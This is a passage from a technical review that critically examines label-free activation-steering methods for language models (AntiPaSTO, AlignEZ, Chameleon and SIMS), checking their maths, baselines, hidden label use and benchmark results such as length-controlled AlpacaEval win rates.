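| Responsible | 14.4 ± 3.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
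| Friendly | 12.8 ± 15.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Ambitious | 8.9 ± 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Traditional | 8.3 ± 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Courageous | 7.3 ± 9.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 |

AntiPaSTO has the highest average for five of the six values, but its lead over the better prompt exceeds one standard deviation only for honesty and "traditional". Even the honesty score varies within the paper. AntiPaSTO averaged 21.4 on the same model in the runs that tested its components, about ten points below the main result.

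The lead over simple prompts held on other small models, though the scores fell sharply at 4 billion parameters:

| Model | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompt | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | Default |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | Default |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | Default |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | Default |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 19.9 | Best of several |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.9 | 17.2 | Best of several |
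| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 0.0 | Best of several |

Most random starting points failed on the three largest models, and Clark reports the best run from a limited search. The high scores for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B therefore show that the method can work at that size, but not how well a single attempt would usually do. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with AntiPaSTO than with a simple prompt, even after the search.

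Prompting can score low even when it changes many answers. On Gemma-3-4B, the simple prompt flipped 20.8% of answers in the intended direction and 23.9% in the wrong one. It changed far more answers than AntiPaSTO did, but with little control over which way they went.

### Whether two words can replace labels

Clark says the human contribution is exactly two choices, the words "honest" and "dishonest". This is accurate for the 800 training pairs, since nobody judges which text in a pair is better. But Clark uses labels in the validation set to fix the orientation, and the value labels in DailyDilemmas to compute the score. For the three largest models, Clark also uses the test labels to choose the settings, by picking the run with the best Steering F1.

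The method may also rely on labels from the model's earlier training. AntiPaSTO scored zero on the base version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Clark suggests that this may be because the base model cannot follow instructions. Developers commonly teach this ability with human-written answers and preference labels, so the two words may work only because the model has already learned from many examples supplied by people.

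The direction contains whatever the model associates with "honest" as opposed to "dishonest", which may include playing a role, and the words themselves provide no way to check this. Suppose the first number of an activation shows whether the model is being sincere, and the second whether it is playing an unfamiliar character. If the honest instruction gives (1, 0) and the dishonest one gives (−1, 2), the difference is (2, −2), which reflects sincerity and acting equally. More pairs would not help, because every pair has the same flaw.

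Zou and colleagues' honesty direction separated new statements under the honest and dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy, but a direction that only detected which character the model had been told to play would do equally well. They also showed the direction responding to a lie that the model told without being instructed to. This is better evidence that it tracks honesty, although it comes from a few selected conversations.

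Clark's control questions are a more direct test. The next table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 trained for reasoning. Each number is the average log-odds of the labelled answer, so 0 means yes and no are equally likely.

| Questions | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty dilemmas | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

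Arithmetic moved slightly more than honesty. A broad notion of honesty could explain that, since a liar might also give wrong sums. But Clark wanted to change only answers to moral questions. Arbitrary preferences moved the most, by 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about five. A choice between blue and red has no honest answer, so at least part of the effect must come from something other than honesty.

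That other component could also help on the dilemmas. Clark counted 145 in which honesty conflicts with another value, most often self-interest (52 cases). A direction for behaving well in general, or for imitating a virtuous character, would also favour honesty over self-interest. Dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with kindness or loyalty would better separate these explanations, but choosing and scoring them would again require labels.

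Even a pure honesty direction would not replace labels for truth. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements, and an honest model as one that states what it believes. Steering a model towards honesty can't correct a false belief, but a labelled set can at least show that the resulting answer is wrong. AntiPaSTO's tests include no steering method built from labelled examples, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using two opposite words instead.

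## AlignEZ: editing activations with preference pairs the model writes itself

In AlignEZ, the model describes a helpful and a harmful assistant and then answers each question as both. The steering directions come from the differences between the activations of the finished answers, whereas AntiPaSTO's paired texts stop before the model has answered. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) proposed AlignEZ and revised it substantially in 2025 under the title *Alignment, Simplified*. Unlike Clark, they compared their method with steering vectors built from labelled examples.

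The AlignEZ paper tests the method on four base models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. These models had not been trained to follow instructions or preferences, and Clark's adapter may have relied on such training.

### How the model writes its pairs

A person supplies two short phrases for each kind of task. For writing, the phrases are "creative" and "dull and boring". The rest is automatic:

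1. Give the model a test question, tell it that it is a creative assistant, and let it complete a sentence about what its answer should do. Repeat this with the other phrase.
2. Give it the question twice more, once with each description, and let it write the two answers.
3. Drop the pair if the activations of the two answers are too similar, since the model has probably ignored one of the descriptions.

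Base models follow instructions unreliably, so some of the descriptions they write don't fit their purpose. Adila and colleagues grouped the descriptions from Llama 3.1 8B and printed a typical one from each group. Many were suitable, such as "Give the wrong answer" for a bad mathematics assistant, but those for a malicious assistant included "Demonstrate a commitment to protecting animals from harm".

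The method needs no training, but it adds computation. For each question, the model writes two descriptions and two practice answers before the steered answer, so it generates five pieces of text instead of one. An operator could avoid most of the extra computation by reusing the directions for later questions of the same kind.

### From pairs to directions

AlignEZ takes the activations at the last token of each answer from each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. For each pair, it subtracts the harmful answer's activation from the helpful one's, then applies singular value decomposition to the differences. This gives perpendicular directions of length 1. The first accounts for as much of the differences as any single direction can, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Unlike principal component analysis, AlignEZ doesn't subtract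 the average first, so it keeps any shift that all pairs share.

The next step depends on the task. To make answers more helpful, the method changes the activation x along each direction θ by

x ← x + tanh(x · θ)θ.

The function tanh is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at −1 and 1, so no single direction moves the activation by more than 1. To remove harmful content, the method uses

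x ← x − ReLU(x · θ)θ,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. This removes the whole component along θ if it is positive and changes nothing otherwise.

A filter selects the directions for each question. It keeps directions along which the question's activation has a zero or negative component for the first rule, and those along which the component is positive for the second. Adila and colleagues introduced the filter to stop a few directions from dominating the edit.

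The method then edits five layers, an arbitrary number. It picks the layers where the question's activation has the longest projection onto the selected directions. This requires no labels, and the strength of the edit is fixed in advance, whereas Raj needed hundreds of labelled examples to choose a layer and a strength. However, doubling all the activations in a layer doubles the length of the projection, so a layer can rank high just because its activations are large.

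### The sign problem

Two invented pairs show why it matters that singular vectors have no fixed orientation.

| Pair | Helpful answer | Harmful answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (3, 1) |
| B | (1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) | (3, −1) |

The first direction lies along the first number, which is positive for both helpful answers and negative for both harmful ones. A program may return it as (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and both are correct. Suppose the model is about to write its first token, so the activation being edited is the activation for the question. The next table shows the result of applying the filter and the two printed rules to that activation's first number.

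| Before the edit | Direction returned | After the tanh rule | After the ReLU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | 1.76 | 1 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | −1.76 | −1 |
| −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

When the direction points to the harmful end, as (−1, 0) does, both rules either help or do nothing. If it points to the helpful end instead, the tanh rule pushes a harmful activation further toward the harmful end, and the ReLU rule removes the helpful component. The formulas don't ensure that the direction points to the harmful end. Reversing θ leaves tanh(x · θ)θ unchanged, so the sign of θ affects the tanh rule only through whether the direction passes the filter.

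Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix includes a step that fixes the sign. The code might include one, but it was still "coming soon" when Adila (2025) described the method in a post with the same title as the paper. The post gives only the tanh rule.

A simple fix, which needs no labels, would be to reverse any direction whose dot product with the average difference, (3, 0) in the example, is negative. The directions would then all point to the helpful end, and the operator could add a positive multiple of each. This would not work for the second number, where the differences for pairs A and B have opposite signs and average to zero, so that axis has no helpful end.

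The tanh rule could still work without a fixed sign if the model already tends towards a helpful answer, because the rule enlarges the existing component. This is close to the intuition in Adila's post that the pretrained model already contains the information needed for alignment and the method amplifies it. But the rule would then strengthen a bad tendency in the same way. Swapping the helpful and harmful answers in every pair would test this, because the swap leaves the axes unchanged. If the printed rules are complete, the steered model should improve about as much as before.

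### How good the pairs are

Adila and colleagues scored the self-written answers with a reward model, so their evaluation still depends on preference labels. The table shows how often the supposedly helpful answer scored higher than the harmful one it was paired with.

| Model | Mathematics and coding (%) | Reasoning (%) | Writing (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.9 | 59.9 | 56.2 | 55.8 |
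| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.5 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 71.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 53.4 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 73.6 |

The average is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's main text reports only some of these figures, ranging from about 56% to 72%. The lowest figure, 46.4%, may be partly a mistake, because the appendix gives the same average scores for that model's safety answers as for the 1-billion-parameter model's. Larger models wrote clearly better pairs only for safety.

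Having the model generate more pairs did not solve the problem, because their quality declined as the number grew. In the 2024 version, Adila and colleagues suggested contrasting the answers on several qualities instead of just one, such as helpfulness.

If 39% of pairs are reversed, a difference of means would need about 21 times as many pairs as it would with none reversed. AlignEZ doesn't need these extra pairs, because reversing a pair doesn't change the singular vectors. But pairs whose answers differ mainly in something other than quality, such as length, can still add or tilt directions.

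In the 2024 version, Adila and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, without outside labels, whether the method would work for a given model. They trained a classifier to tell the "helpful" answers from the "harmful" ones, labelling each answer only by the instruction that produced it. The classifier's accuracy on new answers generally rose with the benefit from steering, most clearly for Mistral 7B. High accuracy shows that the two groups differ, but a classifier that recognised a rude tone would also achieve it.

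### Results against labelled steering

The main test covers four tasks: mathematics and coding, common-sense reasoning, writing, and resisting requests for harmful content. For each question, GPT-4 scored the steered and unsteered answers, presented in random order, from 1 to 10. The measure is the net win rate, the percentage of steered answers that scored higher minus the percentage that scored lower. For mathematics and coding on Llama 3.2 1B, AlignEZ won 41.0% of the comparisons and lost 38.4%, a net win rate of 2.6 points.

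The labelled baselines were ITI and CAA. Their vectors came from 300 examples in hh-rlhf, a collection published by Anthropic in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Four models and four tasks give 16 results for each method:

| Method | Preference labels used for the directions | Results with a net gain | Average net win (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignEZ | None | 14 of 16 | 7.2 |
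| ITI | 300 | 12 of 16 | 3.6 |
| CAA | 300 | 9 of 16 | 7.4 |

AlignEZ was therefore more consistent than CAA but no stronger on average. CAA's nine gains must have averaged at least 13 points to produce that result, while AlignEZ's fourteen gains must have averaged at least 8. Consistency matters to someone without labels, who cannot easily tell whether steering has made a model worse.

If steering had no effect and each result were a coin toss, 14 or more gains out of 16 would occur about 0.2% of the time, and 9 or more about 40% of the time. AlignEZ very probably changed something that GPT-4 rates more highly. Individual results are much less certain. If the 2.6 points came from 200 questions, for instance, the standard error would be about 6 points.

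The paper's examples of improved answers raise doubts about what GPT-4 was rewarding. In a word problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. The unsteered model answered $250 and the steered model $380, so steering made the error larger. In a riddle, David has three sisters who each have one brother, and the question is how many brothers David has. The answer is none, because David is the one brother. The unsteered model answered three, and the steered model wrote that nobody could tell.

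A third example asks for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Both answers ignored the rule, but the steered one was short, while the unsteered one gave a long list of compliments, such as being a great plumber. Steering clearly succeeded only in the safety example, where the steered model declined to write a thread calling global warming a hoax and the unsteered model wrote it. In this small selection, steering improved the style of the answers more than their correctness.

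A separate test of factual accuracy fits that reading. It splits an answer into single claims and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. With AlignEZ, the share of supported claims fell from 45.8% to 45.2% on Mistral 7B and from 44.4% to 43.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, so the method did little harm to accuracy but did not improve it.

### Whether the labelled baseline was fair

The preferences in hh-rlhf concern general conversation. They suit the safety task, but a vector built from them has no particular reason to improve mathematics or creative writing. AlignEZ built its directions from the test questions themselves, with phrases that resemble the instructions to GPT-4:

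| Task | Phrase for the good assistant | Phrase for the bad assistant | GPT-4's main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | intelligent and accurate math reasoning | useless and misleading | accuracy and relevance |
| Reasoning | intelligent reasoning | useless and misleading | accuracy and relevance |
| Writing | creative | dull and boring | creativity and depth |
| Safety | responsible and safety-first | malicious | safety and harmlessness |

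Part of AlignEZ's advantage may therefore come from using preference pairs that match the task being tested. That is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that self-written pairs can replace labels for the same task. Researchers could test that by having people compare 300 pairs of answers to these questions by these criteria, then building the baselines from those labels.

Adila and colleagues chose the settings for ITI and CAA on questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that is also part of the test collection. This gave both methods an advantage over AlignEZ, which ran with fixed settings.

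AlignEZ also differs from both baselines in both its data and its editing rule. Building a CAA vector from AlignEZ's own pairs would separate their effects. If that vector performed as well as AlignEZ, the useful part would be the self-written answers, and the filter and tanh rule would add nothing.

The main table also doesn't compare AlignEZ with simply using the "helpful" answer from the second step, which would take less computation. The model has already written that answer, with its own description of a good answer in the prompt, so the comparison would require no new text. In the ITI experiments, a prompt with worked examples outperformed steering. Without a comparison to the "helpful" answer, it is unclear how much the edit adds beyond putting the description in the prompt.

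The 2024 version tested the method together with a prompt of hand-written example answers. Steering raised the net win rate by another 6.6 points on average, so in that test it added to the prompt's effect. But the examples were written to imitate models that had already been aligned.

### Saving labels in DPO

AlignEZ can also help when only a few labels are available. Adila and colleagues used DPO to train models on different shares of UltraFeedback, a data set of preference labels from GPT-4. A model trained on 1% of the data and then steered with AlignEZ did about as well as one trained on 25%. This combination still uses labels, but 96% fewer than the second model.

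The benefit shrank as the share of labelled data grew, which one would expect if steering and training both bring out the same behaviour. DPO also made only one pass through the data, so the model trained on 1% of it had few chances to learn from its examples. More passes might have narrowed the gap without more labels.

### Several preferences and mathematics

An operator who has a separate direction for each quality can combine them. Adila and colleagues steered models towards pairs of qualities drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They weighted the two qualities α and 1 − α, raised α from 0.1 to 0.9, and scored the outputs with reward models. The scores followed the weights closely for the pair of harmlessness and humour, but changing the weights had little effect for helpfulness and harmlessness.

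Adila attributes this to a correlation between the two qualities, so that raising one while lowering the other largely cancels out. In the extreme case, both would share one direction v, and the combined push would be αv + (1 − α)v = v for any α. This is a significant limit because operators often want to trade off these two qualities, for example to make a model refuse less without becoming harmful.

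When applied to all three qualities at once, AlignEZ raised every score. It also scored higher on helpfulness and harmlessness than a model trained with human feedback and prompted to show all three. The scores come from reward models, which can favour a style over better content, and the appendix examples suggest that AlignEZ changes style easily.

On mathematics problems, where scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste, AlignEZ improved models that specialise in mathematical reasoning by at most 1.9%. Adila and colleagues attribute this small gain to a stronger tendency to reason step by step instead of jumping to an answer, and they present it as a proof of concept.

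### What the theorems assume

The paper includes two theorems about when the method should work. Both assume that an activation is a sum of concepts, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. Some concepts are helpful, some harmful and the rest neutral. The theorems also assume that each steering direction contains a fixed amount γ of its intended concept, plus random amounts of all the others that average zero.

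Let α be the amount of a helpful concept in the activation before the edit, and let N be the expected total of the squared random amounts in the steering direction. The second theorem states that the expected amount after the edit is at least

(1 + γ²/(γ² + N))α.

With γ = 1 and N = 0.25, the amount rises by at least 80%. Under the first theorem, which concerns removal, the same values leave at most 20% of a harmful concept on average, plus a term for interference from the other directions.

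N adds up over thousands of dimensions, so a little randomness in each can ruin the result. If a direction has 4,096 neutral components with a standard deviation of 0.05, N is about 10. The guaranteed rise is then only 9%, and up to 91% of the harmful concept may remain, before counting interference.

The theorems also assume away the sign problem by taking one set of directions as helpful and another as harmful, instead of deriving that division from the singular vectors. The bound for helpful concepts holds only when α is positive. If α is −1, the same edit changes it to about −1.8, the same error as in the invented example. The theorems also describe a simplified method that edits only the last layer and replaces tanh and ReLU with a plain projection.

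### The 2024 version

The first version of AlignEZ found helpful directions with singular value decomposition and harmful ones with CCS, and it edited the layers where the CCS loss was lowest. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that the method closed an average of 31.6% of the gap between a base model and its developer's fine-tuned version. *Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?*, another 2024 workshop paper, reports that it closed 17% of the gap on three sets of safety questions.

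These percentages are less reliable than they look, because they divide by the fine-tuned model's lead over the base model, which is sometimes tiny. On one criterion, AlignEZ had a net win of 5 points over Mistral 7B and the fine-tuned version had a net win of 1, so this counted as an improvement of 500%. The raw numbers are more informative for Llama 2 7B, whose fine-tuned version had a large lead. Over six sets of questions, AlignEZ beat the base model by an average of 3.3 points and the fine-tuned version beat it by 23.8, so editing without labels achieved about 14% of the gain from fine-tuning.

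### Adapting a model to one person

In *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025), the same group applied self-written pairs to personal preferences, for which labels are especially scarce. Their method, Chameleon, has the model read up to ten items from a user's history, describe what the user seems to like, and separately describe a neutral style. The model then answers new questions twice, once to suit the user and once in the neutral style, and these answers form the contrast pairs.

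Chameleon uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find directions typical of the personal answers, and CCS to find a direction that separates the personal answers from the neutral ones. It doubles the activation's components along the SVD directions and removes its component along the CCS direction. Neither operation depends on the component's sign, since doubling turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −2, and removal turns both into 0. The method used to find a direction determines whether Chameleon doubles or removes the component along it, but removal erases the personal end of the CCS direction as well as the neutral end.

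The tests have fixed answers taken from real users, so they don't need a judge model. The table shows accuracy at choosing the tag that a user gave to a film.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, history in the prompt | 0.198 | 0.238 |
| LLM-REC, a prompting method | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| ALOE, a fine-tuning method | 0.307 | 0.333 |
| Chameleon | 0.396 | 0.420 |

Chameleon also did best at predicting product ratings and at rewriting tweets in a user's style, though by smaller margins. On Mistral, Chameleon reduced the average rating error from 0.497 without steering to 0.407, while ALOE reduced it to 0.423.

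A history of film tags or product ratings serves much the same purpose as labels, because each tag or rating is a person's verdict on a particular example. The method requires very few of them, and users supply them in the ordinary course of using a service. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody annotated anything for the method.

The vectors may also have captured less about each person than the results suggest. Zhang and colleagues pooled the pairs of 100 users to find the directions, then applied them to users with no history. Accuracy on film tags was still 0.363 on Mistral and 0.390 on Flan-T5. If the unsteered models do about as well on these users as on the others, more than four fifths of the gain remained, and most of the improvement would come from learning how people in general tag films.

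## SIMS: repeated steering from answers the model samples and ranks

Self-Improving Model Steering (SIMS) has the model answer each prompt several times and builds its contrast from the best and worst answers. It then steers the model, samples new answers and repeats. AlignEZ, by comparison, gets its worse answers by telling the model to be dull or malicious. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Model Steering*, call SIMS the first work on steering without external supervision, although AlignEZ came a year earlier. In most of their experiments, an outside model trained on preference labels ranks the answers.

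### One round of the loop

SIMS starts from prompts without answers. Zhu and colleagues took them from the UltraFeedback preference data and discarded the answers and rankings. Each round runs as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, which has no steering in the first round.
2. Rank the answers and sort them into a preferred set and a rejected set.
3. Run both sets through the unsteered model and record the activations at each layer.
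4. Fit a steering function that turns activations of the rejected kind into activations of the preferred kind.
5. Attach this function to the unsteered model, and use the result to sample answers in the next round.

In the printed algorithm, each new steering function replaces the last one, so edits don't accumulate across rounds. Later rounds differ from the first because a steered model generates the answers. Nobody names a behaviour to change, so the ranker's ordering of the answers determines both what the steering changes and in which direction.

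| Variant | Ranker | Answers used |
|---|---|---|
| SIMS | PairRM, a small reward model | Preferred and rejected answers from this round |
| SIMS-PR (prompt ranking) | The model itself | Top and bottom answer for each prompt in this round |
| SIMS-CS (contrast sampling) | PairRM | Top and bottom answer for selected prompts from all rounds |

PairRM compares two answers and scores which is better. SIMS-PR prompts the model to rank its own answers in the order people would prefer them.

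Contrast sampling keeps every prompt and its answers in a memory and picks the prompts with the highest reward. If p is the probability that an answer beats the model's typical answer to the same prompt, the printed reward is the highest p minus the highest value of 1 − p. Three invented prompts show that this does not measure contrast:

| Values of p | Printed reward | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
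| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.55 − 0.55 = 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15 | 0.45 |

The formula gives the same reward to the prompts with the widest and narrowest gaps. It favours prompts where one answer stands out above the rest. This doesn't match Zhu and colleagues' description of picking the most informative pairs, though they may have run something different from what they printed.

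### How HPR turns an activation

For step 4, Zhu and colleagues use Householder pseudo-rotation (HPR), which changes an activation's direction but not its length. Pham and Nguyen (2024) developed HPR in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* after noticing that activations in the same layer have roughly equal lengths. Adding a large steering vector breaks this pattern and can turn the output into gibberish.

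For each layer it edits, HPR trains a linear probe, σ(θ · a), which classifies an activation a as preferred or rejected, and a small neural network, which predicts how far to rotate the activation, from 0 to 180 degrees. The network's training target is the angle between the two answers' activations when the input comes from the rejected answer, and zero when it comes from the preferred one.

While the model writes, HPR leaves an activation alone if the probe classifies it as preferred. Otherwise it computes the mirror image on the preferred side,

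a′ = a − 2(θ · a)θ/(θ · θ),

and turns a towards a′ by the predicted angle, which may stop short of a′ or go past it.

Suppose θ is (1, 0) and a is (−3, 4). The probe gives a probability of 0.05, so HPR edits the activation. Its mirror image, (3, 4), is 74 degrees away. If the network predicts 90 degrees, the result is (4, 3). All three vectors have length 5. HPR leaves an activation that starts at (3, 4) unchanged, whereas CAA with a vector of (6, 0) would move it to (9, 4) and almost double its length.

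Ranking mistakes affect HPR differently from a difference of means. If the ranker swaps a share e of the pairs at random, the network learns a weighted average of the right and wrong targets. If the correct rotation is 90 degrees and e is 0.3, it learns to rotate rejected activations by 63 degrees and preferred ones by 27, though the probe should still prevent most preferred activations from being rotated.

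HPR, using labelled answers from TruthfulQA, raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 29.6% to 51.8%, compared with 33.7% for ITI. Removing the angle network lowered it to 30.1%. The gain on a Mistral model was under one point, which is less than the standard error. These results come from the older version of the test, so the probe may have learned that version's clues to the correct answers.

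### Three rounds to pass the labelled baseline

Zhu and colleagues tested SIMS mainly on llama3-8b, with answers cut off at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Their main test, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the raw win rate is the average probability GPT-4o gave to the tested model's answer. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. The labelled baseline is HPR fitted once to UltraFeedback's own answers and rankings.

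| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.86 | 3.35 |
| Labelled baseline | 18.36 | 5.12 |
| SIMS, round 1 | 11.89 | 4.00 |
| SIMS, round 2 | 13.16 | 4.31 |
| SIMS, round 3 | 20.06 | 5.93 |
| SIMS, round 4 | 19.98 | 5.77 |
| SIMS, round 5 | 20.12 | 5.83 |
| SIMS-PR, round 1 | 12.28 | 3.93 |
| SIMS-PR, round 5 | 20.42 | 5.59 |
| SIMS-CS, round 4 | 20.51 | 5.83 |

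After one or two rounds, SIMS was well behind the labelled baseline on AlpacaEval. After three, it led by 1.70 points on the length-controlled rate and 0.81 on the raw rate. It also led by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. SIMS's scores barely moved from the third round on, and Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping there. SIMS-PR reached its best length-controlled rate in the fifth round, the last they ran, so it may not have peaked.

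The labelled baseline needed far less data than SIMS. As Zhu and colleagues increased the data from 10 samples to 5,000, the baseline's length-controlled win rate rose only from 18.36% to 19.12%, while that of SIMS went from 4.18% to 20.55%. With 10 samples, SIMS had a raw win rate of 1.50%, less than half that of the unsteered model. The figures are not fully consistent, since SIMS scores 11.02% with 1,000 samples in this test and SIMS-CS scores 20.49% with the same number in another. Still, ten labelled prompts apparently did almost as well as thousands of prompts with self-written answers.

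The comparison also varies both who ranks the answers and who writes them. The baseline's pairs contain answers by other models, while SIMS uses answers by the model it steers. Activations from a model's own answers may work better for steering it. Fitting HPR to llama3-8b's own samples, ranked by GPT-4, would show how much of SIMS's lead comes from using the model's own answers.

The method also depends on the model's answers varying in quality. On a 1-billion-parameter model, all three variants ended with a length-controlled rate of 0.92% and a raw rate of 0.11%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a model this small writes short, repetitive answers, which give the steering function little to learn from.

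### Why the two win rates move so differently

After one round, the length-controlled rate had quadrupled while the raw rate had risen by only 0.65 points. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compute the length-controlled rate by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(model + length + instruction).

The terms stand for the model's general strength, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled rate.

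Treating each average as a single comparison gives a rough estimate of the length term. A length-controlled rate of 11.89% means the model and instruction terms add to −2.0. The raw rate of 4.00% requires a total of −3.2, so the length term must be about −1.2. The same calculation for the unsteered model gives a length term of +0.2. After steering, the regression therefore attributes many more of the losses to length, even though both models had the same 128-token limit. Perhaps the steered answers were shorter than the unsteered ones, or their lengths happened to correlate with losing.

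A gap of this size can arise without any improvement in quality. Dubois and colleagues tried to cheat their own measure by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This gave a raw rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled rate of 12.2%, both close to SIMS's rates after one round. Their selective cutting differs from a uniform limit, so this doesn't prove that the gain is an artefact.

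A control experiment by Zhu and colleagues adds to the doubt. They assigned 500 samples to the preferred and rejected sets at random, which removed all information about quality, but the length-controlled rate still rose from 2.86% to 6.03%.

The results with a limit of 2,048 tokens are a better guide:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.63 | 21.80 |
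| Labelled baseline | 22.86 | 22.05 |
| SIMS | 26.35 | 23.69 |
| SIMS-PR | 26.91 | 24.42 |
| SIMS-CS | 27.99 | 25.55 |

Without steering, the model now wins more than a fifth of the comparisons, so the low scores at 128 tokens came mostly from cutting its answers short. SIMS gains 5.7 points on the length-controlled rate instead of 17.2. It gains 1.9 points on the raw rate, where the standard error of a single score is about 1.5. Its lead over the labelled baseline is larger on both measures than it was at 128 tokens.

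Even the gain of 5.7 points could partly reflect length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled rate of another model based on Llama 3 8B ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length requested in the instructions.

### The labels inside PairRM

In plain SIMS, PairRM grades the model's samples instead of a person, but PairRM was itself trained on labels. Its model card, published by the LLM-Blender project, lists six preference data sets used in training. They include hh-rlhf, the source of the labelled baselines in the AlignEZ experiments, as well as comparisons of summaries, web-based answers and chatbot conversations.

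The sixth is UltraFeedback. Zhu and colleagues discarded its labels for the prompts they used, but PairRM had already been trained on the data set that contained those labels.

Zhu and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that human annotators ranked UltraFeedback's answers. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because the labelled baseline uses GPT-4's labels, beating it does not show that SIMS can match human labels.

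PairRM was also trained on human judgments. The summary comparisons, the web-based answers and the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf contain about 230,000 human comparisons, by Cui and colleagues' count. At the earlier price of $0.67 each, they would cost about $155,000. Anyone can now reuse PairRM for free, so plain SIMS is cheap to run, but the labels PairRM was trained on still determine which answers count as better.

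Plain SIMS is therefore not label-free, since a trained judge marks every sample that goes into the steering function. The same is true of SIMS-CS, which produced the best scores at full length. *SIMIT* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, sets the standard that the model being improved must be the only learned model involved. SIMS-PR meets this standard while it builds its steering function, so it is the label-free variant.

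Evaluating SIMS-PR still involves labels from GPT-4o, whose verdicts are used to pick the best round and measure success. The model had probably also learned from human preferences before the experiment. Its tidy sample answers and its score of about 21% against GPT-4 Turbo suggest that it was the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. A base model might not be able to rank its answers.

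### When the model ranks its own answers

SIMS-PR, which does not use PairRM, scored slightly higher than plain SIMS at full length and nearly as high at 128 tokens. This is more impressive because the judge, GPT-4o, may rate answers much as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4's labels influenced both the labelled baseline and PairRM.

Eight benchmarks, most with fixed answers, gave similar results and avoid the problem of length. They cover reasoning, general knowledge, sentiment, truthfulness and toxicity. The unsteered model averaged 59.7, the labelled baseline 61.6, plain SIMS 62.0, SIMS-PR 62.5 and SIMS-CS 63.6. SIMS-PR, the label-free variant, scored 2.8 points above the unsteered model and 0.9 above the labelled baseline.

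With only two answers per prompt, self-ranking did much worse, with a length-controlled rate of 6.83% for SIMS-PR compared with 14.21% for plain SIMS. With ten answers, the rates were 19.75% for SIMS-PR and 20.16% for plain SIMS. A likely reason is that the best and worst of ten answers are easy to tell apart, while two random answers are often close in quality. SIMS-CS, which uses PairRM as plain SIMS does, scored 11.21% with two answers, so the choice of ranker may not explain the whole gap.

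A model that ranks answers may also favour its own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reviews evidence that models can recognise text they wrote, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty explains most of this apparent bias. They took questions where a judge model had given a worse answer than its rival, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model. If the judge still picks the poor answer about as often, it can't be favouring itself.

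On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model used for SIMS, gave its own worse answers 39.1% of the vote on average. It gave other models' equally poor answers about 32%, a difference of 6.8 points that reflects real self-preference. Across four sets of earlier experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining bias was larger in some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, where it was 22.9 points.

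A model's preference for its own writing matters less in SIMS-PR than in a comparison between models, because the same model wrote all the candidates. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style as one source of self-preference, so the ranker may still rank steered answers lower when they have drifted from its usual style, which would limit the steering.

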